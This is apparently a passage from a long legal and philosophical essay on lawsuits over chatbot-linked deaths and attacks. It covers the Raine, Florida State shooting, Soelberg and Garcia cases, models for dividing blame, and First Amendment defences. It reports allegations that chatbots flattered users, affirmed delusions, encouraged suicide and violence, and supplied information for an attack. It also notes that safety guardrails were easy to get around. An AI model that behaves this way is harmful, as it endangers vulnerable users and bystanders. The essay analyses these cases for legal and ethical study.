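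The plaintiff doesn't have to prove actual knowledge, though. In a negligence case, she can argue that OpenAI should have known about the danger, because its software processed every message and could have scanned it for warning signs. Her best evidence is Ikner's reported questions about how Florida punishes school shooters. But he reportedly asked them in the last hours and minutes before the shooting, when even an alert reviewer might not have had time to reach the police.

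She would do better to argue that ChatGPT should have stopped helping, whether or not OpenAI had a duty to report users to the police. A refusal takes no longer than an answer, and it doesn't require the company to identify anyone. But if the answers were freely available facts, she would still have to show that spending a few more minutes searching online would have changed what he did. Her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting would help her here, if the messages support it, because he couldn't have looked up encouragement tailored to him.

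### Where the cases stand

As of 1 December 2026, the families in the California cases were still litigating whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Judges have ruled for one side or the other on several procedural matters, but those rulings are weak evidence of who will win.

The Raine case is part of a large group. In the February 2026 order, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated twelve similar suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. He left out a thirteenth because he had no information that its lawyers had given proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy paused the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge could take over. He did not decide whether any of the allegations were true. By December the group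 had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal.

*Lyons v. OpenAI*, the suit by Soelberg's estate, is in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because state courts were already dealing with the killing of Adams. Under the Colorado River doctrine, which comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case, a federal judge may step aside for a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve everything in the federal case, Daily Journal reports. His order allowed the suit to continue in federal court but didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Soelberg's death.

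OpenAI's motion to dismiss the Florida State suit raises the more basic question of whether the law would give the plaintiff any remedy even if her factual allegations were true. The judge assumes they are true when deciding the motion. If OpenAI wins, the case could end without anyone examining the messages in court, but if it loses, the plaintiff still has to prove her allegations.

In April 2026, a San Francisco judge in the suit over the alleged stalker ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers. The order does not settle whether OpenAI is liable. Judges make such orders to protect people while a case continues, often before they have heard all the evidence.

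Procedural rulings can still affect the outcome, because a plaintiff whose case is not dismissed can demand documents. Chambers notes that even companies that eventually win may first have to disclose their design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. These records are the most likely to show what OpenAI foresaw and what it could have changed.

A court could penalize OpenAI for misleading parents even if the states suing it never prove that ChatGPT contributed to anyone's death. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, guardrails that users can easily get around, and whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Counting Florida's earlier suit, courts in nine states are due to consider many of the same claims.

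## How blame is divided among user, model and company

A jury that finds OpenAI at fault for a death may still have to decide how much of the fault was the user's. People often treat blame as a fixed total, so that when one party bears less, the others bear more. If blame works this way, a company becomes less guilty whenever it can show that the user was guilty too, and if the model can't be blamed, someone else has to bear its share.

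In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman denied that there is "just so much responsibility to go around" and argued that one person's blame doesn't lessen another's. Suppose Carl and Dora push a parked car into a lake, and either of them could have done it alone. Carl would have been fully to blame if he had acted alone. Dora's help changes nothing about what he did, what he knew or how freely he chose, so it can't make him less to blame. *Enhancement and desert* makes the same point about three people who rob a shop together. Few of us would give each of them a third of the sentence we would give someone who robbed a shop alone.

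Philosophers disagree more about a car so heavy that Carl and Dora both had to push to move it. Zimmerman thought Carl would still be fully to blame. Any push works only in the right circumstances, such as a slope or a released handbrake, and he saw no reason why it should matter that one of those circumstances was Dora's push. Critics reply that her push was part of what moved the car, so Carl only partly caused the loss and is less to blame for it. But even on their view, a gust of wind that supplied the missing force would have reduced his blame just as much, so Dora's guilt makes no difference to it.

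So a company can't reduce its moral blame merely by proving that the user was to blame. It has to show something about itself, for instance that its contribution was small or that it had no reason to expect harm. The guilt of Uthmeier's imaginary human adviser also doesn't have to pass to anyone when the adviser is software. OpenAI is to blame for whatever it did wrong in building and selling ChatGPT, and that blame could be much less than a human adviser's, or more.

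One person's blame sometimes falls as another's rises, as when someone deliberately feeds a man's delusion until he attacks his neighbor. But the delusion itself excuses the man, and it would excuse him equally if a fever had caused it.

In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish how many things a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame. They argue that members of a group that does harm can be to blame for one another's contributions, and that the more they influence one another, the more of those contributions they are to blame for. Shared intentions and common knowledge have the same effect. A user has no shared intentions or common knowledge with a company whose staff never read his messages.

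### Dividing the damages

Damages are a fixed sum because a family's loss is the same whether one party or two caused it. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages must add up to 100. The model gets no share, because juries divide fault among people and organizations.

Suppose a California jury sets a family's damages at $10 million, with $2 million for lost income and other financial losses and $8 million for the loss of the dead person's love and companionship. The jury finds the user 60 percent at fault and the chatbot company 40 percent. If the user died by suicide and his family is suing, the company pays 40 percent, or $4 million, and his family bears the other $6 million.

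If he killed a neighbor and the neighbor's family is suing, the company pays more. California makes each wrongdoer answerable for all of the financial losses, but only for its own share of the others. The company therefore owes

$2 million + (0.40 × $8 million) = $5.2 million.

The neighbor's family can claim the other $4.8 million only from the killer or his estate, which may have nothing.

California juries divide fault between careless businesses and violent criminals. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's parking lot sued the bar for poor security. The jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the victim.

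Other states divide damages differently. Since 2023, Florida has barred most people who are more than half at fault for their own harm from recovering anything for negligence, so the first family would probably get nothing there. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court refused to let a store with poor security reduce its share by blaming a gunman in its parking lot. The court reasoned that it would make little sense to excuse the store because of the danger it should have guarded against. Florida's legislature has since changed the rule for owners of commercial property, but OpenAI isn't being sued as one. If the judge in the Florida State suit follows *Merrill Crossings*, OpenAI may not be able to reduce its damages by blaming Ikner.

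These percentages determine who pays how much for a loss, and are a poor guide to how guilty anyone is. Criminal courts, which are more concerned with guilt, don't make co-defendants' sentences add up to a fixed total. *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* gives the example of murder laws in states such as Connecticut, which hold everyone who took part in certain felonies responsible if someone dies.

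### Counting the other encouragers

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure one party's responsibility for an outcome. An act that didn't cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For an act that did, the degree is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If she wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

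Suppose a man is furious with his neighbor and will attack him if at least one confidant approves. Only a chatbot approves, and he attacks. He would not have attacked without its approval, so k is 0 and the chatbot's reply has a degree of 1. If an online forum also approves, we have to make one change, removing the forum's approval, before the attack depends on the chatbot's reply. So k is 1, and the chatbot's reply and the forum's approval each have a degree of 1/2. The man's own decision has a degree of 1 in both cases, because without it there is no attack.

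These degrees aren't shares of a single whole, since they add up to 2 in both versions. Yet the chatbot's degree falls by half merely because the forum joined in. Zimmerman would reject that as a measure of guilt. If a man consulted ten flattering chatbots, any one of which would have been enough, each would have a degree of only 1/10, so companies would, perversely, be least responsible when the whole industry was sycophantic.

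*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) instead assigns blame to a group and then divides it using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount of blame they add when members join the group one at a time, across every possible order. Suppose a group is to blame if its members could together have prevented the attack. With one encourager, either he or the man could have prevented it alone, so each gets half the blame. With two, the man could still have prevented it alone, but both encouragers would have had to stay silent to prevent it.

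| | One encourager | Two encouragers |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | Man 1, chatbot 1 | Man 1, chatbot 1/2, forum 1/2 |
| Shapley value | Man 1/2, chatbot 1/2 | Man 2/3, chatbot 1/6, forum 1/6 |

The Shapley value always divides a fixed total, which suits a bill for damages. It gives an odd result here as a measure of guilt, because the man's blame rises from a half to two thirds when a second voice urges him on. More encouragement would normally be a reason to judge him less harshly.

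Chockler and Halpern's measure also depends on how we describe the case. Suppose the chatbot replied first, the man made up his mind, and he never read the forum's answer. The forum then has a degree of responsibility of 0. The chatbot's degree is 1 if we may imagine that the forum's answer would not have persuaded him, or 1/2 if we rule that out as unrealistic.

Because people act without knowing all the facts, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. The marksmen know that only one of their rifles has a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame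 of 1/10.

Suppose a human adviser encourages a man who might be planning an attack. The adviser thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this encouragement alone would lead to an attack, a 10 percent chance that the man has another sufficient encourager, and an 80 percent chance that he is only writing a thriller. The adviser's degree of blame is

(0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 1/2) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.15.

We can also calculate blame from what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who treats a patient with a drug, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known of the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. If nobody at OpenAI read Ikner's messages, the company's degree of blame is close to zero when calculated from what its staff knew, but it could be much higher when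 calculated from what they should have known. The formula doesn't determine how much they should have known.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the other choices a person had out of their measure of blame. A friend who wants the neighbor dead and a friend who carelessly says "good for you" could therefore have the same degree of blame, even if one of them could more easily have said something better. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal, as Hart and Honoré did, but still leaves out what the friend wanted.

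### Grading a contribution

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) brings intentions back in. It makes blame for contributing to someone else's wrong depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution was, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the formula as

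CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP).

CB is the contributor's blame. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether he acted voluntarily and whether he knew, or could and should have known, that he was contributing and that the act was wrong. BF is the badness of the wrong. CF, the contribution factor, depends on things such as how essential his help was, how close it was to the act and whether he could have undone it. SP is shared purpose.

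This example compares a reply that encouraged a killing with one that only supplied a fact. All the values in the table are invented. RF and CF range from 0 to 1, and BF and SP range from 0 to 10.

| Contributor and reply | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser, encouraging | 0.8 | 10 | 0.6 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Human adviser, informative | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model, encouraging | 0 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
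| Model, informative | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Company, encouraging | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Company, informative | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The human adviser who encouraged the killing scores (0.8 × 10 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 4) = 8.0. He had a good idea of what the man was planning and partly wanted it to happen. The adviser who supplied a fact had some reason to be suspicious but didn't want a killing, and the fact was easy to find elsewhere.

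If the model can't be responsible for anything, it gets zero blame for both replies, however much its words contributed. The company gets less blame than the human adviser because nobody there wanted the killing and because designing the model is further removed from the act. The company's score depends mostly on what it should have known. If managers had ignored clear warnings that the model encouraged violence, RF might be 0.9, and the company's blame for the encouraging reply would rise from 2.0 to 3.6.

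Even then, the company is much less to blame than the human adviser would have been. Some of the adviser's blame was for wanting the man dead, and nobody at the company wanted that. So the missing 4.4 points shouldn't be added to the company's score, or to the killer's, just because the model can't be blamed.

The formula depends on how bad the killing was, not how guilty the killer was. Lepora and Goodin discuss Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim does the worse thing by pulling the trigger, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, Soelberg's delusions may have made him less to blame for killing his mother, but they didn't make the killing any less bad, so they are no reason to be more lenient toward anyone who fed them.

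Suicide doesn't fit the formula well, for much the same reason it doesn't fit accomplice law. BF measures how wrong the principal's act was, and Adam Raine wronged no one else by dying. But if we set BF at zero, someone who carelessly encouraged a suicide without wanting it would get no blame. A better measure would be how badly the encourager treated the person who died.

The second half of the formula is also flawed because it doesn't multiply shared purpose (SP) by badness. It assigns as much blame to someone who eagerly shares a shoplifter's purpose as to someone who eagerly shares a murderer's. Anyone using the formula has to correct for this by giving SP a lower value for lesser crimes.

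In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) say that people who cooperate in a wrong are all co-principals rather than merely complicit, and that each bears full responsibility for the outcome. If a human had given Jonathan Gavalas his missions, as his father alleges Gemini did, that person would arguably be a co-principal, having written the plan.

The blame that the formula measures is sometimes provisional. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the scheme to doctors whose fertility clinics promote unproven treatments. They argue that a doctor who knowingly contributes has something to answer for, but that whether she is to blame overall depends partly on how she responds, such as by objecting to the policy or reducing her own part in it. By this reasoning,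 OpenAI's efforts to make later models less sycophantic count in its favor, though less so for deaths that happened while it delayed.

### How onlookers assign blame

Jurors will divide the blame if these cases reach trial, so it matters how ordinary people judge someone who followed an AI's advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. They had 51 people and GPT-4 write advice for and against a selfish choice. Sixty other people then chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon offset scheme. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, and some read none.

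A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They were told what the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they didn't read the advice itself. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent.

On average, the judges spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 if the advice had recommended selfishness and 6.12 if it had recommended generosity. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The source of that advice made almost no difference, since the judges spent 4.35 points when it came from a person and 4.33 when it came from GPT-4.

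In a study by Leib and colleagues, people punished selfish choosers equally whether they had followed advice from an AI or a person, but thought those who had followed an AI were more responsible.

The rating scale may explain part of this gap. Each judge rated responsibility on a single scale from 0 (the chooser was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), with 50 meaning that they shared it equally. Assigning less responsibility to one therefore meant assigning more to the other. A judge who thought that GPT-4 couldn't be responsible for much had to rate the chooser as more responsible, even if she thought no worse of him, but she could still punish him as much or as little as she liked.

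Some of the leniency may also have been a reward for following advice of any kind. The judges spent slightly more on punishing generous people who had ignored a person's selfish advice (2.24 points) than on punishing generous people who had received no advice (1.92 points). Mr Justice Hilliard did not treat Jaswant Singh Chail more leniently because the chatbot had encouraged him, but Chail already had his plan when he started talking to the chatbot, whereas the choosers read the advice before they decided.

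Experiments have produced mixed results on how much people blame the AI itself. In two studies of bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree, both as advisers and as decision-makers, but praised AI decision-makers less than human judges. Leib and colleagues cite other studies in which people blamed humans more than machines for harmful mistakes and were angrier when a human discriminated than when an algorithm did. They also cite a finding that experienced managers who want to share responsibility for a decision prefer a human adviser to an algorithm, perhaps because they expect less of the blame to fall on an algorithm.

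Participants in Leib and colleagues' experiment could punish only the person who had made the choice, not the adviser or the company behind it. Jurors in the Raine case could make OpenAI pay, but they could not punish ChatGPT or the user, who is dead. Leniency toward a badly advised person in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much jurors would demand from the company.

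## When persuasion is protected as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing most speech, so jurors who wanted to make OpenAI pay might never get the chance. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, the Supreme Court held that this protection also applies to lawsuits between private parties, because a court that awards damages for someone's words is using the state's power against the speaker. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) applies this principle to the suits against AI developers, of which one tracker counts nearly 100. Tone works for FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, and argues that companies should rarely be liable for information a chatbot gives.

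A company can accept, for the sake of argument, that its chatbot's words led to a death and still ask the judge to dismiss the case because those words are protected speech. To judge that defense, it helps to know why anyone would want to protect harmful persuasion.

### The moral case for protecting persuasion

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob may act before anyone can answer, whereas a newspaper reader has time to think and to read the dealers' reply.

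Like the newspaper reader, a chatbot user is usually at home and can stop whenever he wants. But the chatbot's reply can reach him just as he is deciding whether to act, and nobody else is in the conversation to disagree with it.

Mill also thought that if people may do something at their own risk, others must be free to advise them to do it. He had doubts only about advisers who make a living by promoting what society considers an evil, such as gambling-house keepers. Chatbot companies don't profit from users' deaths, but if they profit from keeping unhappy people talking, they are more like the gambling-house keeper than a friend with bad judgment.

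The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed Mill's idea into a principle in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972). He argued that the state may not restrict speech on the ground that it gives people false beliefs or convinces them that a harmful act is worth doing. Suppose Scanlon tells a competent adult to rob a particular bank and gives him arguments for doing it. If the man robs the bank, the law should not hold Scanlon responsible, because the man used his own judgment in deciding to act on the advice. Scanlon thought that people who see themselves as autonomous can't let the state decide which arguments they are fit to hear.

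His principle protects someone who gives others reasons to act, but not someone who supplies the means. An inventor who discovers an easy recipe for nerve gas may not hand it out, because the recipe makes killing easier without convincing anyone that killing is right. A man who recommends robbing a bank also loses his protection if he helps prepare the robbery or provides crucial information about the bank.

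Under this principle, the state could punish some of a chatbot's assistance but hardly any of its encouragement. That seems backward if we care about which reply was worse, since telling a boy that he should die is worse than telling a stranger when a building is busy. Scanlon could agree, because his principle is only about what the state may restrict.

David Strauss, a constitutional lawyer, defended a similar principle in "Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression" (1991). He argued that a liar controls what people do by controlling what they believe, and that a government does much the same when it censors an argument because the argument might convince them.

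By then Scanlon had abandoned his 1972 principle as too rigid, because it made even ordinary rules against deceptive advertising hard to justify. In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), he proposed weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders instead. Audiences want to hear arguments, but also have reason to want protection from influences they can't detect, such as subliminal advertising. This later view is more plausible for chatbots, partly because it counts the interests of bystanders like Suzanne Adams, who never joined her son's conversations and died after them. Its drawback is that officials have to weigh these interests, and the 1972 principle was attractive because it left them so little discretion.

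### Manipulation, delusion and children

Scanlon limited his 1972 principle by saying that a man who recommends robbing a bank could be guilty of a crime if his listener was a child or legally incompetent, and he knew or should have known it. American courts have relied on a similar assumption that listeners are competent adults. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the operator wasn't liable for the taunts, because the visitor was an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties". Tone cites the case to argue that a chatbot's advice deserves the same treatment as a stranger's. But many of the users in the lawsuits were children or, according to their families, delusional, so the court's reason for excusing the taunts doesn't apply to them.

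Strauss's argument from autonomy covers only persuasion that appeals to reason. It doesn't protect lies, which interfere with a person's judgment as much as censorship does. A sycophantic chatbot's agreement resembles an honest opinion but carries no information, because the chatbot would have agreed whatever the user said. The argument therefore gives little reason to protect it. But there are other reasons not to punish it. People flatter one another all the time, so prosecutors who could punish insincere agreement could go after almost anyone.

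A delusion doesn't remove all of a person's ability to weigh reasons. Jaswant Singh Chail was psychotic, but he gave himself up after remembering being told that his purpose was to live. Someone who cares about autonomy should want people like him to keep hearing reasons, but it doesn't serve their interests to hear confirmation that their persecutors are real.

Mill excluded children from the argument of *On Liberty*, but American law protects some speech directed at them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that the basic principles of free speech don't change when a new medium appears.

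Courts have also worried that protecting the most vulnerable would deprive everyone else. In 1989 Sheila Watters sued the maker of Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game, over her son's suicide, saying he had become so absorbed in the game that he couldn't separate it from reality. According to Tone, the federal appeals court that ruled against her feared that the only way to keep the game from every fragile player was to stop selling it. That was true of a boxed game, but a chatbot's maker has a less drastic option, because a chatbot can discuss suicide frankly with a philosophy student and differently with a boy who says he wants to die.

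### The Brandenburg test in a private chat

American courts draw Mill's line between the newspaper and the mob with a test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a filmed rally that there might have to be revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims over chatbots, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the plaintiffs can meet this test.

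Suicide doesn't fit the test well, because it isn't a crime and so arguably isn't "lawless". If a chatbot urged one user to attack his neighbor and another to kill himself, judges who read the test literally could deny protection to only the first message, even though it would be perverse to protect the second one more.

Speech is "directed to inciting" a crime only if the speaker intends the crime and the words urge it. Telling Stein-Erik Soelberg that his mother was spying on him didn't urge him to do anything, however dangerous it was. Factual answers of the kind OpenAI describes in the Florida State case don't urge anything either. Most validation and assistance therefore fall outside the test, whatever the speaker intended.

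To count as incitement, speech must call for imminent action. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected an antiwar protester who had said the crowd would take the street later, because he wasn't calling for immediate action. A chat that lasts for months usually contains many messages about some indefinite future and perhaps a few about tonight. Only the messages about tonight can count as incitement, even if the others did more to change the user's mind. The allegations against Google come closest to meeting this requirement. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the plaintiff alleges that Gemini created a countdown clock for Jonathan Gavalas the day before he died.

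In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis had explained why urgency is required. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, he wrote, the remedy is more speech. That remedy works better for a public speech than for a private chat. Soelberg's conversations lasted long enough for someone to answer everything the chatbot told him, but the people who might have done so weren't part of them. They would have needed access to the chat, or he would have needed to ask them.

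In the invented numbers used earlier to explain causation, encouragement raised a distressed user's yearly risk from 2 to 3 in 10,000, which is too low to call *likely*. But a court should look at the particular listener. The same words could be very likely to lead to harm if he had already said goodbye to his family and asked whether to go ahead. The long conversation helps the plaintiff here because it can show what state he was in when the message arrived.

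### Intent when the speaker is a model

Even a message that says "do it now" may not meet the *Brandenburg* test for incitement if nobody intended anything by it. If a model has no intentions of its own, a plaintiff has to find intent elsewhere. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes AI output as partly a conduit for the training data, the developers' choices and random variation, without suggesting that a model acts with purpose. The people who wrote the training data had never heard of the user, the developers didn't see the conversation, and random variation involves no intent.

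The company's general knowledge of the risk doesn't easily establish the mental state required for incitement. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that incitement presumably requires purpose or knowledge, so a plaintiff might not have to prove that anyone wanted a death. But knowing that some user will probably come to harm isn't the same as knowing that a particular message will lead a particular man to kill. Tone accepts that repeated warnings could strengthen a claim that the harm was foreseeable, but denies that they would show the company intended it.

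A judge could instead infer the aim of a message from its wording. In *Hess*, the Supreme Court considered what could rationally be inferred from the protester's language. If a reply plainly urges a man to attack someone tonight, it seems odd to protect it more because a program wrote it. The intent requirement exists partly to keep speakers who choose words badly out of prison and to keep others from being too frightened to speak, but a model can't go to prison and isn't frightened.

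But the developer of an AI model can be sued, and would respond by changing the model. Tone points out that a newspaper can check each sentence before publication while an AI developer can't, so the developer may block whole subjects to protect itself. That would hurt users, especially people who want to talk about suicide without being turned away. This is a much better argument against broad liability for whatever goes wrong than against liability for plainly urging someone to kill, because users have no reason to want a model to do that.

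### Manuals, magazines and a false friend

Three American decisions mark how far these protections extend when words lead to a death.

*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who died while apparently trying a dangerous practice described in the magazine. The author had repeatedly warned readers not to attempt it. A jury awarded damages to the boy's mother, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict because the article didn't advocate the practice, let alone incite anyone to try it. The judges traced the idea of incitement to fear of crowds, quoting Mill's example of a mob outside a corn dealer's house, and doubted whether written material could ever count as incitement.

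OpenAI could compare the magazine's warnings with the many times it says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to get help. The comparison is imperfect because Raine's parents allege that other replies encouraged his suicide. ChatGPT also responded to each message Raine wrote, while the boy who read the magazine had only a fixed text.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a man hired by Mildred Horn's former husband had followed the book when he killed her, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The families sued the publisher, Paladin, which conceded for the purposes of its legal motion that it had intended to attract and help criminals, but argued that the book was still protected. The court disagreed because the families were suing over deliberate help with murder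 rather than the advocacy of ideas. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

The *Hit Man* decision shows that a plaintiff can sometimes win without meeting the *Brandenburg* test, if the words are detailed help with a crime. This gives the Florida State plaintiffs an argument that *Brandenburg* doesn't. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about times, places, weapons and media attention. But Paladin, the book's publisher, conceded that it intended to assist criminals, and OpenAI is unlikely to concede that. The court did say that a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing, but it is harder to infer intent from ChatGPT because, unlike *Hit Man*, it has many lawful uses.

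The decision closest to the suicide cases is *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a depressed young woman and befriended suicidal strangers. He falsely promised to die with them and gave them information about methods. Two of them died, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji, an eighteen-year-old student, in Canada. Minnesota convicted him under a law against advising, encouraging or assisting suicide.

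The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on "advising" and "encouraging". It accepted that the state has a compelling interest in saving lives but thought those words covered too much speech, including general discussion and moral support from people with no direct part in a death. It upheld the ban on "assisting", which can include giving someone information that enables a suicide. At a new trial, a judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel over both deaths, but a state appeals court later upheld only the conviction for assisting Drybrough's suicide.

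Under this reasoning, the First Amendment might give the most protection to the speech described in the worst allegation in the Raine case, that ChatGPT advised Raine not to leave a sign for his parents. That speech looks like advice or encouragement, whereas the alleged information about methods looks like assistance. The Minnesota court distinguished encouragement from assistance much as Scanlon had in 1972. It was less willing than Strauss to make an exception for deception, since it refused to deny protection to Melchert-Dinkel's words merely because he had lied about who he was and what he planned.

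Other courts don't have to agree with the Minnesota decision. In *Carter*, Massachusetts judges upheld a conviction that rested entirely on words because they thought the words had overpowered a young man's will. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if a state may punish someone for pressing a particular person to die at the moment of decision, but not for encouragement in general. The Minnesota court could have preserved more of the state's law by reading "encourages" that narrowly.

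### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first American ruling on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech came from the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida. He had spent months in intimate, sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the allegation that the chatbot asked him whether he "had a plan" for suicide. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after their last exchange. Screenshots in an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center show that the chatbot told him in that exchange to come home to it as soon as possible.

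The last message to Setzer shows how hard it can be to apply the *Brandenburg* test to a fictional character's words. It came immediately before his death, so it was urgent, but its literal meaning was that he should come home. A human who sent it knowing that Setzer used "home" to mean death would have been urging him to die, but one who thought they were playing a love scene would not. The earlier messages could show which meaning a reader should have understood.

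His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to features such as a memory that captures a "psychiatric profile of our kids". The defendants asked the court to dismiss her suit and, according to Futurism, argued that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly results in suicide. They also warned that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. Character Technologies said it cared about users' safety and pointed to suicide-prevention resources, which it had announced on the day Garcia sued.

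On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She made several decisions that are easy to confuse:

- Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, without needing to show that the chatbot had rights.
- She would not yet treat the chatbot's replies as speech, because the defendants, as Futurism quotes her, had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" should count.
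- The app counted as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway let the claims for wrongful death and deceptive business practices proceed but dismissed the claim that the defendants had deliberately inflicted emotional distress. The law firm Akin titled its summary *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), which overstates the ruling. Conway held only that the defendants hadn't yet shown that the chatbot's output was speech.

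Free speech advocates objected even to this. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism is partly fair. Printed words in a language people understand would ordinarily count as speech, and Conway could have said more about why a program's words should be different. But she was deciding only whether Garcia's case could continue, and a trial judge can reasonably leave a hard constitutional question open until there is evidence.

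The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order. The settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death or that the First Amendment defense would have failed.

### Speech or product behavior

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson make the most influential argument for protecting chatbot output in "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023). They argue that the rights of the people who make and use a chatbot protect what it writes, whether or not the chatbot itself can speak. They give particular weight to users' rights to read and to speak. Someone who asks about abortion, war or religion has an interest in the answer, whatever produced it.

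*The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) finds support for this in older cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had none. A federal appeals court later refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat isn't a person. Dobson Santiago points out that this left open whether a person who wanted to hear Blackie had a claim.

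This argument is convincing as a reason to count chatbot output as speech. Otherwise a government could order chatbots to praise the president, and no user could object. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) similarly argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what answers AI may give.

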